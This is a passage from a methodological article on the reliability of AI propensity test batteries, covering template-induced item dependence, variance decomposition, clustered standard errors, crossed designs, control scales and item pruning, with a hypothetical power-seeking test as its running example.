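The disposition's share is 71%, so only the last alpha is right. Grouping the items in threes hardly helps, because fourteen of these groups share each context. A researcher who isn't sure which feature matters can repeat the calculation for each recorded feature and look for large drops in alpha.

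### How many templates would be enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable a test would become if it were longer. It has the same form as standardised alpha, with m templates in place of k items and r as the correlation between two template totals:

reliability = m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

In the power-seeking test, r is 40/210, or .19. Setting the reliability to .80, a common target, and solving for m gives 17 templates. At twenty items per template, the test would have 340 items, but one with fewer variants per template could reach the same reliability with far fewer items.

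| Items per template | Correlation between template totals | Templates needed for .80 | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .19 | 17 | 340 |
| 5 | .17 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | .10 | 36 | 36 |

The formula assumes that new templates would be as closely related to power-seeking as the existing ones. The estimate of r is also uncertain. With 24 models, the 95% interval for a template-level alpha of .54 runs from about .17 to .78. The number of templates needed could be anywhere from six to about a hundred, so 17 is a rough planning figure.

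### Models with a factor for each template

With enough respondents, researchers can model the templates explicitly. In a bifactor model, each item loads on a general factor and on one factor for its own template, and the factors are uncorrelated. In the power-seeking test, every item would load .32 on the general factor and .63 on its template's factor. The 100 general loadings add up to 31.6, which squares to 1,000. Dividing that by the total variance of 1,850 gives an omega hierarchical of .54. An omega that also counts the template factors would be .97, so researchers who report "omega" need to specify which one they mean.

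DeMars compares the bifactor model with the testlet response model, which has fewer parameters. For 100 items in five templates, the bifactor model estimates 200 loadings, while the testlet model estimates 100 loadings and five template effects. The testlet model requires the ratio between an item's two loadings to be the same for every item in a template, so an item that is especially good at revealing power-seeking must also be especially sensitive to the server setting. Li, Bolt and Fu, whom DeMars cites, thought the opposite might be more reasonable and found that their data fitted better without this restriction.

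Another option is to fit an item response model that treats each template's total as one item with many possible scores. This avoids the dependence between items from the same template, but discards information about which items produced the total. Treating every pattern of answers as a separate category would keep that information, but twenty yes-or-no items have more than a million possible patterns.

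Adding template factors that aren't needed makes a model's estimates less accurate. DeMars also simulated tests without any dependence, and the bifactor model estimated the items' difficulties and loadings somewhat less accurately than a model without template factors. Those simulations had 2,000 respondents, and the loss of accuracy would matter more in a smaller sample.

A bifactor model needs at least three templates, several items from each, and far more respondents than most propensity studies have. Hundreds of personas might be enough for a study of how one model plays different characters. But 24 models are too few to estimate 200 loadings reliably, even if the software returns estimates.

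As a compromise for tests with many respondents, Li proposes fitting an ordinary item response model that ignores the templates, then widening its standard errors using a design effect calculated from variance components. In Li's simulations, the widened standard errors were about right for testlets of different lengths and strengths.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory needs much less data because it estimates a few variances instead of a loading for every item. These variances measure how much of the variation in scores comes from respondents, templates, and combinations of the two. The following table adds an assumed template component of .20 to the power-seeking example. For simplicity, it assumes that items from the same template have the same average score.

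| Component | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Differences in models' general level of power-seeking | .10 |
| Template | Differences in how much power-seeking each template draws from models on average | .20 |
| Respondent by template | Differences in how individual models react to particular templates | .40 |
| Residual | Reactions to single items, and chance | .50 |

Researchers can calculate two coefficients from these components. The relative coefficient shows how well the test ranks models:

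relative coefficient = .10 / (.10 + .40/5 + .50/100) = .54

When every template has the same number of items, this coefficient always equals alpha computed over template totals. The template component is missing because a template that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the models' ranking.

The absolute coefficient adds .20/5 to the denominator, which lowers the result to .44. It is the right choice for comparing a model with a fixed limit, such as a rule that no model may choose the power-seeking option in more than 10% of scenarios. An unusually provocative set of templates could push every model over that limit.

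Both coefficients appear in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which treats models, templates and formats as separate sources of error in ratings of people. The study used every combination of five factors, so its analysis has 31 effects. It had only one observation per combination, so it could not separate the five-way interaction from the residual. A propensity battery could likewise separate the effects of scenarios from those of answer formats if it used several formats for each scenario.

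Small samples can produce negative variance estimates. The researchers kept these while calculating the other components and set them to zero only when reporting the results, because setting them to zero earlier would have distorted the remaining estimates.

A small template component, or a small interaction with templates, is evidence only about the features that varied between templates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different versions of a prompt to keep the same rubric, answer format and scoring mode. This is sensible for studying wording, but a battery that passed such a test might still depend heavily on its answer format. The paper also notes that averaging over more prompts does not remove the influence of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. Likewise, averaging over more templates in a propensity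 battery does not remove the influence of the generator if the same one wrote them all.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of commonly used strategies. It argues that prompts matter little based on both their average effects and their interactions with the models, which is the right standard for questions about ranking. It also gives an interval for each coefficient by calculating the coefficient repeatedly from plausible values of the variance components. But three prompt families are very few for estimating how much prompts in general would vary, so such an interval depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

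### What to do with 20 to 40 models

Even four variance components are hard to estimate from a typical sample of models. With the 24 models in the main example, the estimates of b (.40) and a (.10) each have a standard error of about .06. These results would be clear evidence that models react differently to the templates, but only weak evidence that they differ in power-seeking. With 40 models, the standard error for a would still be about .04.

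Template totals, or averages if the templates differ in length, are therefore the practical choice. The researcher can report template-level alpha with an interval, along with the correlations between templates, since five templates produce only ten. The individual correlations are too imprecise to interpret closely. With 24 models, if the true correlation between two templates is .19, the observed correlation will usually fall between about −.23 and .55.

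Leaving out one template at a time is a useful further check. If the model that ranks as most power-seeking drops to the middle without the server items, readers should know that its rank depends on them. Someone who suspects that some templates reflect the disposition better than others could fit a one-factor model to the five template averages. This model has ten parameters, compared with 300 for the bifactor model (counting error variances), but its loadings would still be imprecise.

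The lower reliability makes it much harder to tell models apart. With a reliability of .96, two models' total scores have to be about 0.6 standard deviations apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. With .54, they have to be about 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of pairs that differ significantly falls from about 68% to 18%. A leaderboard based on this test could perhaps separate the top few models from the bottom few, but most of the order in between might not hold for other scenarios.

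### How to read a variance decomposition

Published variance components are easy to misread. For example, in *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave language models detailed personas of police officers and asked what each officer would do in various situations. Experts wrote 20 base scenarios, each with six possible actions, one for each HEXACO trait. GPT-4.1 then wrote variants by changing features such as urgency, threat and time of day. The analysis treated the personas as respondents and divided the variance in their choices into three components.

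| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.090 | 3.75% |
| Scenario | 0.936 | 38.93% |
| Residual | 1.378 | 57.32% |

The scenario component measures only how scenarios differ on average. For example, a scenario about logging drug evidence might lead nearly every officer to choose the conscientious action. Such differences don't make items depend on one another, so a large scenario component isn't evidence of strong local dependence.

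In this decomposition, the expected correlation between two scenarios across personas is

0.090 / (0.090 + 1.378) = .06

The scenario component isn't in the formula, so the correlation would be the same if that component were twice as large or zero.

The small persona component is also easy to misread, because the 3.75% is a share of the variance in single choices. Averaging over many scenarios reduces the residual but not the differences between personas. If the residuals were independent, a total over 150 scenarios would have an alpha of .91.

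The decomposition can't show whether the residuals are independent, which is the main question for local dependence. Yost and colleagues asked each question five times but kept only the most common answer, leaving one value for each persona and scenario. The model also has no persona-by-scenario term, so any reaction particular to one persona in one scenario is part of the residual.

Reactions to a base scenario matter most, because its variants can share them. If half of the residual came from such reactions and the 150 scenarios were spread evenly over the 20 base scenarios, the reliability would be .70 instead of .91.

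Yost and colleagues acknowledge that the residual probably contains interactions. They argue that it isn't just noise, since only 5.3% of combinations had a tie for the most common answer, and they call the persona component a conservative lower bound on the structure due to personas. But a consistent reaction to one base scenario is still error in a measure of a general trait. The five original answers would help separate interactions from chance, and a record of each variant's base scenario would let researchers estimate the term that matters for local dependence.

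The scoring also needs checking. A total variance of 2.404 is too large for choices scored as 0 or 1, which suggests that the researchers numbered the traits 0 to 5 in alphabetical order and decomposed the variance of those numbers. In that case, choices of agreeableness and openness differ by five, while choices of agreeableness and conscientiousness differ by one. A different order would give different percentages. Decomposing the variance separately for each trait, with 1 for choosing that trait's action and 0 otherwise, would avoid this.

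### The precision of one model's score

Sometimes a researcher wants to know how often one model seeks power, not how it compares with others. Reliability coefficients don't answer this, but the templates still matter. The relevant correlation is now between one model's answers to items from the same template, and it includes the templates' average effects as well as the model's own reactions. If n items share each template and this correlation is ρ, then

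design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With twenty items per template and a correlation of .40, the design effect is 8.6, so the 100 items give about as much information as 12 independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers to one prompt and shows that the effective number of answers can't exceed 1/ρ. By the same limit, each template here can count for at most 2.5 independent items, and all five for at most 12.5, however many variants a generator writes.

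If the model chooses the power-seeking option in 50 of the 100 items, the ordinary standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 40% to 60%. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 8.6 gives 14.7 points and an interval from 21% to 79%.

Researchers can estimate the larger standard error directly from the model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into AI evaluation. With SE₀ for the ordinary standard error, k for the number of items and x̄ for their average score, the formula is

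SE² = SE₀² + (1/k²) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same template. If items from the same template tend to be above or below the average together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages and so is the closest of the three to a set of variants made from one template. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5, so it isn't safe to apply the same correction to every test.

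When two models answer the same items, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from their item-by-item differences. Any effect a template has on both models equally then cancels out, but effects that differ between the models remain, so the standard error still needs to be clustered by template.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. With five equally long templates, the squared standard error is about a fifth too small on average. A simple alternative is to divide the standard deviation of the five template averages by the square root of five, and to use a multiplier of 2.78 for the 95% interval instead of the usual 1.96. If this standard error also came to 14.7 points, the interval would run from 9% to 91%, and we would learn almost nothing from the test about the model's behaviour in other scenarios.

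Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar problems in simulations with 3 to 100 questions. Neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true value as often as they should have. Intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters did, but the model had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions that had generated the data. When the data came from other distributions, their Bayesian methods still generally did at least as well as the usual intervals.

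Some recent tools and guidance make these methods easier to use. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes clustered standard errors. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) compare simple averages with mixed models, which can estimate variance components and item difficulty. In their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they also ask evaluators to state whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark itself or accuracy that generalises beyond it.

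*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, states such limits clearly. Its intervals treat 225 short scenarios as a representative sample of possible scenarios, and the paper explains that the intervals don't cover changes to the prompt or template. It also cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had pairs of paraphrased prompts that ranked models in roughly opposite orders. Those tasks measured capabilities, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that models' reactions to a template are small.

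### What a report should state

Readers can't reconstruct the effect of templates from a single alpha and a total number of items. A report on a battery should include:

- the number of templates, the number of items from each, and the features that define a template (for the power-seeking test, five scenarios with twenty items each)
- the number of generators, including the models and prompts that wrote the items
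- the number of respondents and what counts as one, with repeated runs listed separately (24 models with ten runs each, not 240 respondents)
- reliability over items and over templates, with intervals (.96 and .54 in the main example), or a statement that template-level reliability can't be estimated because there is only one template

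## How should new items be generated?

Researchers who write new items can prevent some of the dependence among items that scoring can only reveal. The simplest step is to use more templates with fewer items each. If the power-seeking test had fifty templates of two items instead of five templates of twenty, it would still have 100 items, but the disposition's share of the variance in total scores would rise from 54% to 88%. Alpha would fall from .96 to .92, so it would overstate that share by much less.

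One item per template would be slightly better than two, but with two the researcher can compare correlations within and between templates. The Spearman-Brown formula roughly estimates how many templates a test needs.

### Templates that really differ

The templates have to differ in more than their subject. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes an older kind of automatic item generation, in which computer programs filled in templates designed by experts. The items could be too alike in content and structure. Language models don't need a template, but the items they write can still follow one, as the risk-aversion items in Romero and colleagues' battery do.

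Random details can make scenarios more varied. Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues (2024), in *The creative psychometric item generator*, had GPT-3.5 write fifty word lists, each with three names, a place and an action. Every scenario for their test of creative problem-solving had to use a different list. The lists vary who is involved and where, but not the kind of problem. For a power-seeking test, a researcher could also randomize the kind of power available, who gives the instructions, and whether the assistant gains power by acting or by failing to hand something back.

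Asking a generator for variety is less reliable. A 2024 re-examination of Perez and colleagues' questions added one of 15 instructions to each prompt, such as to use a historical setting or to present a moral dilemma. Compared with the original datasets, the questions' embeddings were spread 2.9% more widely on average by one measure, and 1% less evenly by another.

### A crossed design

A crossed design includes every combination of the features' levels. This example has 120 combinations, so one item per combination gives 120 items.

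| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Disposition | Power-seeking, deception |
| Template | Ten scenarios |
| Writer | Generator A, generator B, human writers |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, free response |

Researchers can then estimate the effect of each feature from pairs of items that share only that feature. The correlations below would hold if the disposition accounted for 10% of an item's variance, the model's reaction to the template for 20%, and its reactions to the writer and the format for 10% each.

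| What the two items share | Correlation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition only | .10 | The disposition |
| Template only | .20 | Reactions to the scenario |
| Writer only | .10 | Reactions to the writer's style |
| Answer format only | .10 | Reactions to the format |
| None of the four | 0 | A real link between the dispositions, or something the whole battery shares |

The 60 power-seeking items have an alpha of .94, and power-seeking accounts for 47% of the variance in their total. If a single generator had written all 60 in one format, that share would be only 30%. Computing alpha over the ten scenario totals corrects for shared scenarios, but the result would still be .91, so the researcher would have no warning. Reactions to the generator and the format are the same in every scenario, so alpha counts them as agreement between scenarios.

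The feature with the fewest levels can distort the total score the most. Reactions to the scenario account for twice as much variance as reactions to the format in single items, but for less in the total, which averages over ten scenarios and only two formats. Doubling the number of scenarios would raise power-seeking's share of the variance in the total from 47% to 51%, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 55%.

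Some pairs of items share both a disposition and a template. If the two effects are additive, the items in these pairs correlate .30. A higher correlation would mean that models' reactions to a scenario depend on the disposition. For example, models might seek power over servers but not over budgets, which would be a narrow disposition rather than a general reaction to servers.

Test designers should include human-written items as one more source, but not treat them as the standard. In the 2024 re-examination, a language-model judge rated the quality of Perez and colleagues' human-written questions at 7.2 out of 10 on average, and the model-written ones at 8.1. The judge may be biased toward machine prose, but the researchers also found flaws in both sets. Several people should write the human items, because one person's habits can make items similar, as a template does.

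Crossing can't remove anything that all 120 items share. If the human writers and both generators work from the same rubric, a flaw in the rubric will affect every item. Free responses need a judge, so reactions to that format can't be separated from the judge's preferences unless several judges score the responses. With 24 models, estimates of components as small as .10 would be only rough.

This design is a proposal, since no published test of AI propensities seems to have used a full version of it. *Pressure Reveals Character* came closest among the batteries discussed earlier. It used scenarios from two tools and from human writers, but did not report whether models responded differently to the three sources.

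### Control scales

A control scale puts unrelated content into the same templates. For each server item about wider access, the researcher writes another with the same setting, length and answer format, but has the assistant make a trivial choice, such as a colour for a chart, a name for a file or a day for a meeting. This is also a proposal, as nobody appears to have tried control scales on AI propensities.

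Each item should use a different trivial choice. No single preference about the content would then connect the items, so a high alpha would suggest that the templates are inflating it.

No chart colour is more power-seeking than another, so the researcher also has to decide which answer in the control item earns a point. The scored option should have the same role as the power-seeking option in the original item. For example, if the power-seeking option always comes second and has the assistant act without asking, the scored option in the control item should do the same.

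In the main example, if 100 control items drew the same reactions to the five templates, they would have an alpha of .89. Their total would correlate .63 with the power-seeking total, even though the two sets of items share no subject. Subtracting the control score from the power-seeking score would then raise power-seeking's share of the variance from 54% to 90%.

Subtracting a control scale's total is risky if models' reactions to its scenarios are unrelated to their reactions to the power-seeking items. Those reactions could still give the control scale an alpha of .89, but the two totals would be uncorrelated, and subtracting one from the other would lower the share to 37%. The correlation between the scales therefore matters more than the control scale's alpha.

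Control scales can also reveal a habit that affects the whole battery. A model that always chooses to act rather than ask would score high on the control items from all five templates, while comparing correlations within and between templates would not detect this habit. But a low alpha on the control scale doesn't rule out inflation from the templates. A model is unlikely to identify a question about chart colours as a safety test, so the control items may not trigger the reaction that makes the power-seeking items correlate.

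### Pruning items by their text

Many developers would rather generate a large pool of items and discard the redundant ones. The best-known method for doing this without respondents is AI-GENIE, which Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026), in *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, developed for human personality questionnaires. It has five main steps:

1. Generation. A language model writes items for a trait, eight at a time, with two for each of four attributes. For neuroticism these are anxious, depressed, insecure and emotional. Each prompt lists the items so far and tells the model not to repeat them, until there are at least 60.
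2. Embedding. Another model turns each item into a list of 1,536 numbers. The analysis treats these numbers as if they were the scores of 1,536 respondents.
3. Exploratory graph analysis. The items become a network in which links reflect similar embeddings, and an algorithm looks for groups of closely linked items.
4. Unique variable analysis. Where items overlap too much in the network, the method keeps the one that overlaps least with the rest of the pool. It repeats this until no redundant sets remain.
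5. Bootstrap stability. The method repeats the graph analysis on many resampled datasets and removes items that often move from one group to another.

A final graph analysis groups the remaining items, and normalised mutual information measures how closely those groups match the intended ones. It is 0 when the two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues tested AI-GENIE on 7,500 item pools from five language models at three temperatures. Normalised mutual information improved by an average of between 8.68 and 20.03 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Part of this improvement is built in, because the method uses the same embeddings to remove items that fit the groups poorly and to measure the fit of those that remain. The intended groups are also the attributes named in the prompt, so items written for "anxious" could group together because they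 share vocabulary.

Better evidence comes from five nationally representative US samples, in which a total of 4,964 people answered items selected by AI-GENIE. The resulting scales had a structure comparable to that of scales written by experts. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues specify that by "validation" they mean internal structure only, not whether scores predict anything else.

Telling the model not to repeat earlier items seems to matter a good deal. *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics* (Russell-Lasalandra and Golino, 2026) compared six prompt designs. The one with this instruction sharply reduced redundancy and left more items after pruning, except with GPT-4o at high temperature. Redundancy here means similar embeddings, so the result doesn't show that the items draw more varied responses.

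Pruning can also remove content. Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, applied AI-GENIE to 284 questions that researchers had used to judge computer-generated music. Unique variable analysis left 57 questions in six groups. Harmony, a basic part of music, had no separate group because the method had removed questions about it as redundant or placed them in other groups. A language model had put the questions into standard wording, and several began with the same phrase about rating "the generation quality", which may have made them look more redundant than they were.

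Some developers treat AI-GENIE's output as a first draft. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a questionnaire whose developers used AI-GENIE to write items and narrow the set, then tested the remaining items and removed more by hand. This follows the advice in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, which concludes that generating items with AI can't replace theory, expert review or testing with respondents.

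### Different embeddings keep different items

The choice of embedding model strongly affects which items are kept after pruning. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, had two open language models write 32,000 personality items and pruned them with each combination of five embedding models and two methods of building the network. With the stricter network method, the sets of items kept under any two embedding models overlapped by only 41% to 57% on average (the items in both sets as a share of the items in either). With the more lenient method, the overlap was 67% to 76%.

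Similar embedding models can select different items. The two most similar models ranked pairs of items by similarity in nearly the same order (agreement of .874), but their selections overlapped by only 57%. Small differences between models can change whether an item is kept, because that depends on its closest neighbours and on whether it falls just above or below a cut-off.

Each pool started with 20 items for each of four attributes, but the stricter method sometimes removed every item for an attribute. This happened in 119 of 1,596 cases with one embedding model and in 27 of 1,600 with another. The remaining items usually matched the intended groups better than the full pool did, so a researcher who checked only the match could overlook a missing attribute.

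Brooks then used the surviving items to build 40-item questionnaires. Pairs of questionnaires built from the same pool with different embedding models shared a median of six items. Each pool had 8,000 items, so random selections would share fewer than one. An overlap of only six is less worrying if the pool contains many equally good items. Brooks had no respondents, so nobody knows whether the questionnaires would rank people, or AI models, differently.

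The overlap also depended on which model wrote the items. For one pair of embedding models, it was eight percentage points higher for items by Qwen3.5-27B than for items by Gemma 3 27B. The prompt could have a much larger effect. When the prompt named the traits and let the items use those names, one embedding model kept 46 percentage points more of Qwen's anxiety items than another did. The difference was 0.8 points when the prompt described behaviour and banned the names. A researcher therefore can't assume that a pruning method tested on one generator's items will work the same way on another's.

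Researchers could use this instability to check a propensity battery by building two versions with different generators and embedding models and giving both to the same AI models. If the two versions rank the models differently, the choice of items matters. If they agree, the particular wording probably matters little, although both versions could still share a rubric or answer format.

### What pruning by text can't remove

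Two items can share little wording and still get the same answer from a model. One might be about access to a database and the other about control of a hiring budget, but if both offer a choice between acting alone and asking a manager, a model that always asks will answer them the same way. An embedding model would place these items far apart, so pruning by embedding similarity would keep both.

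Removing copies also improves the score less than one might expect, because reactions to the same templates stay in the total. Cutting each template in the power-seeking test from twenty items to four would lower alpha from .96 to .80, but it would also lower the disposition's share from 54% to 49%.

### Common item filters select copies

Once developers have collected responses, they often keep the items that correlate most strongly with the total score, or drop items whose removal raises alpha. Both rules favour items that resemble many others in the pool.

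A pool of 100 power-seeking items might include 40 from the server template and 60 that each have a template of their own. As before, the disposition accounts for 10% of each item's variance and the template reaction for 40%, so all 100 items are equally good measures of power-seeking. But each server item correlates .63 with the sum of the other items, and each of the rest only .24, because so many of the items in the sum share the server template.

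| Items kept | Alpha | Disposition's share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | .95 | 58% |
| The 40 with the highest item-total correlations | .98 | 20% |
| The 60 with the lowest item-total correlations | .87 | 87% |

A developer who followed the usual advice would keep the 40 server items and have the worst of the three tests. Dropping items to raise alpha also makes a test worse. With eight server items and one item each about budgets and hiring, alpha is .84. Dropping the budget item raises alpha to .86, and then dropping the hiring item raises it to .89, but the two deletions together reduce the disposition's share from 24% to 18%.

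The remedy is to correlate each item with a score that excludes the item's own template and weights the others equally. In the pool of 100, this correlation is about .30 for every item, including those from the server template, so the filter no longer favours copies.

Selection can also make items more alike over several rounds of generation. Laverghetta and colleagues used the items that drew the most original answers as examples in the next prompt. In early trials, the selected items tended to become more similar with each round, "sometimes drastically", so the researchers limited how similar the examples could be. This suggests that items can become more alike even when they are selected for the originality of the answers rather than for agreement with a total score.

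### Scalability coefficients

Recent methods for cleaning AI benchmarks also look for items that disagree with the rest. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) predict the scores on one item from the scores on another, using the best-fitting curve that never goes down. They calculate the share of variance the curve explains and give it a negative sign if the two items' scores tend to move in opposite directions. An item's coefficient is the average of these signed values over all the other items, and human reviewers check the items with the lowest coefficients first.

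The coefficient is meant to find items with a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguous wording or the wrong subject. On a set of high-school mathematics questions, it ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the item-total correlation. On two other benchmarks, both methods did so about 87% of the time.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used average correlations between items to flag fifty questions in each of nine benchmarks. Experts found real flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. In one mathematics question, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, included a request for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored better because they avoided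 the stereotype. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations for this analysis.

Propensity batteries could benefit from checks of how each item correlates with the others, because an item scored in the wrong direction will correlate negatively with them. But if a developer reverses the scoring of a whole scale by mistake, the items will still correlate positively with one another, and these checks won't reveal the error.

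The larger risk is that a good item from an unusual template also correlates weakly with the rest. In the pool of 100, all 60 items with their own templates would look more suspicious than any server item. Hardy and colleagues mention using a median or trimmed average instead, which would reduce the influence of locally dependent groups. The median would work here because each server item has 39 partners from its own template and 60 from elsewhere. It would fail if more than half of the pool came from the server template. Both papers use these statistics to choose items for human review, which is much safer than deleting them automatically.

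### Mixed keying

Mixed keying means arranging a test so that a response habit raises the score on half the items and lowers it on the other half. With agree-disagree statements, this means writing half in the opposite direction. As the earlier ten-statement example showed, this makes the total a better measure of the disposition but lowers alpha.

Scenarios can be balanced in the same way. A cautious model might choose to do nothing whenever servers are involved. In half of the server items, the power-seeking option could be to take wider access, and in the other half it could be to keep access that the assistant should give up, so the habit cancels out. If the template reactions consist entirely of such habits, balancing all five templates raises the disposition's share from 54% to 95%, while alpha falls from .96 to .91. Each template has to be balanced separately, because habits that differ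 between templates won't cancel otherwise.

Mixed keying can't remove the effect of a model's reaction to the content. If a model seeks power over servers but not elsewhere, it will take the access in half of the items and keep it in the other half. Both choices raise its score, so they don't cancel out.

Reversing items also has side effects. A reversed item may not measure the exact opposite of the original, since a model that fails to give up access isn't necessarily trying to gain it. The two halves of the test will then correlate weakly, just as they would if models differed in how readily they agree. A control scale of statements on unrelated subjects can help distinguish these explanations, because a habit of agreeing should appear there too. Reversed items can also form a separate factor, as in the questionnaire for dental technicians, and researchers may then drop them.

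Item filters can also undo mixed keying. With seven forward and three reversed items, and the same variances as in the earlier example, each forward item correlates .56 with the sum of the other items, while each reversed item correlates only .06. Dropping the reversed items raises alpha from .74 to .88 but lowers the disposition's share from 67% to 35%. Contreras's scales similarly lost their balance when he chose items by their loadings. Developers can avoid this by selecting forward and reversed items in pairs within each template, so that rejecting one also removes the other.
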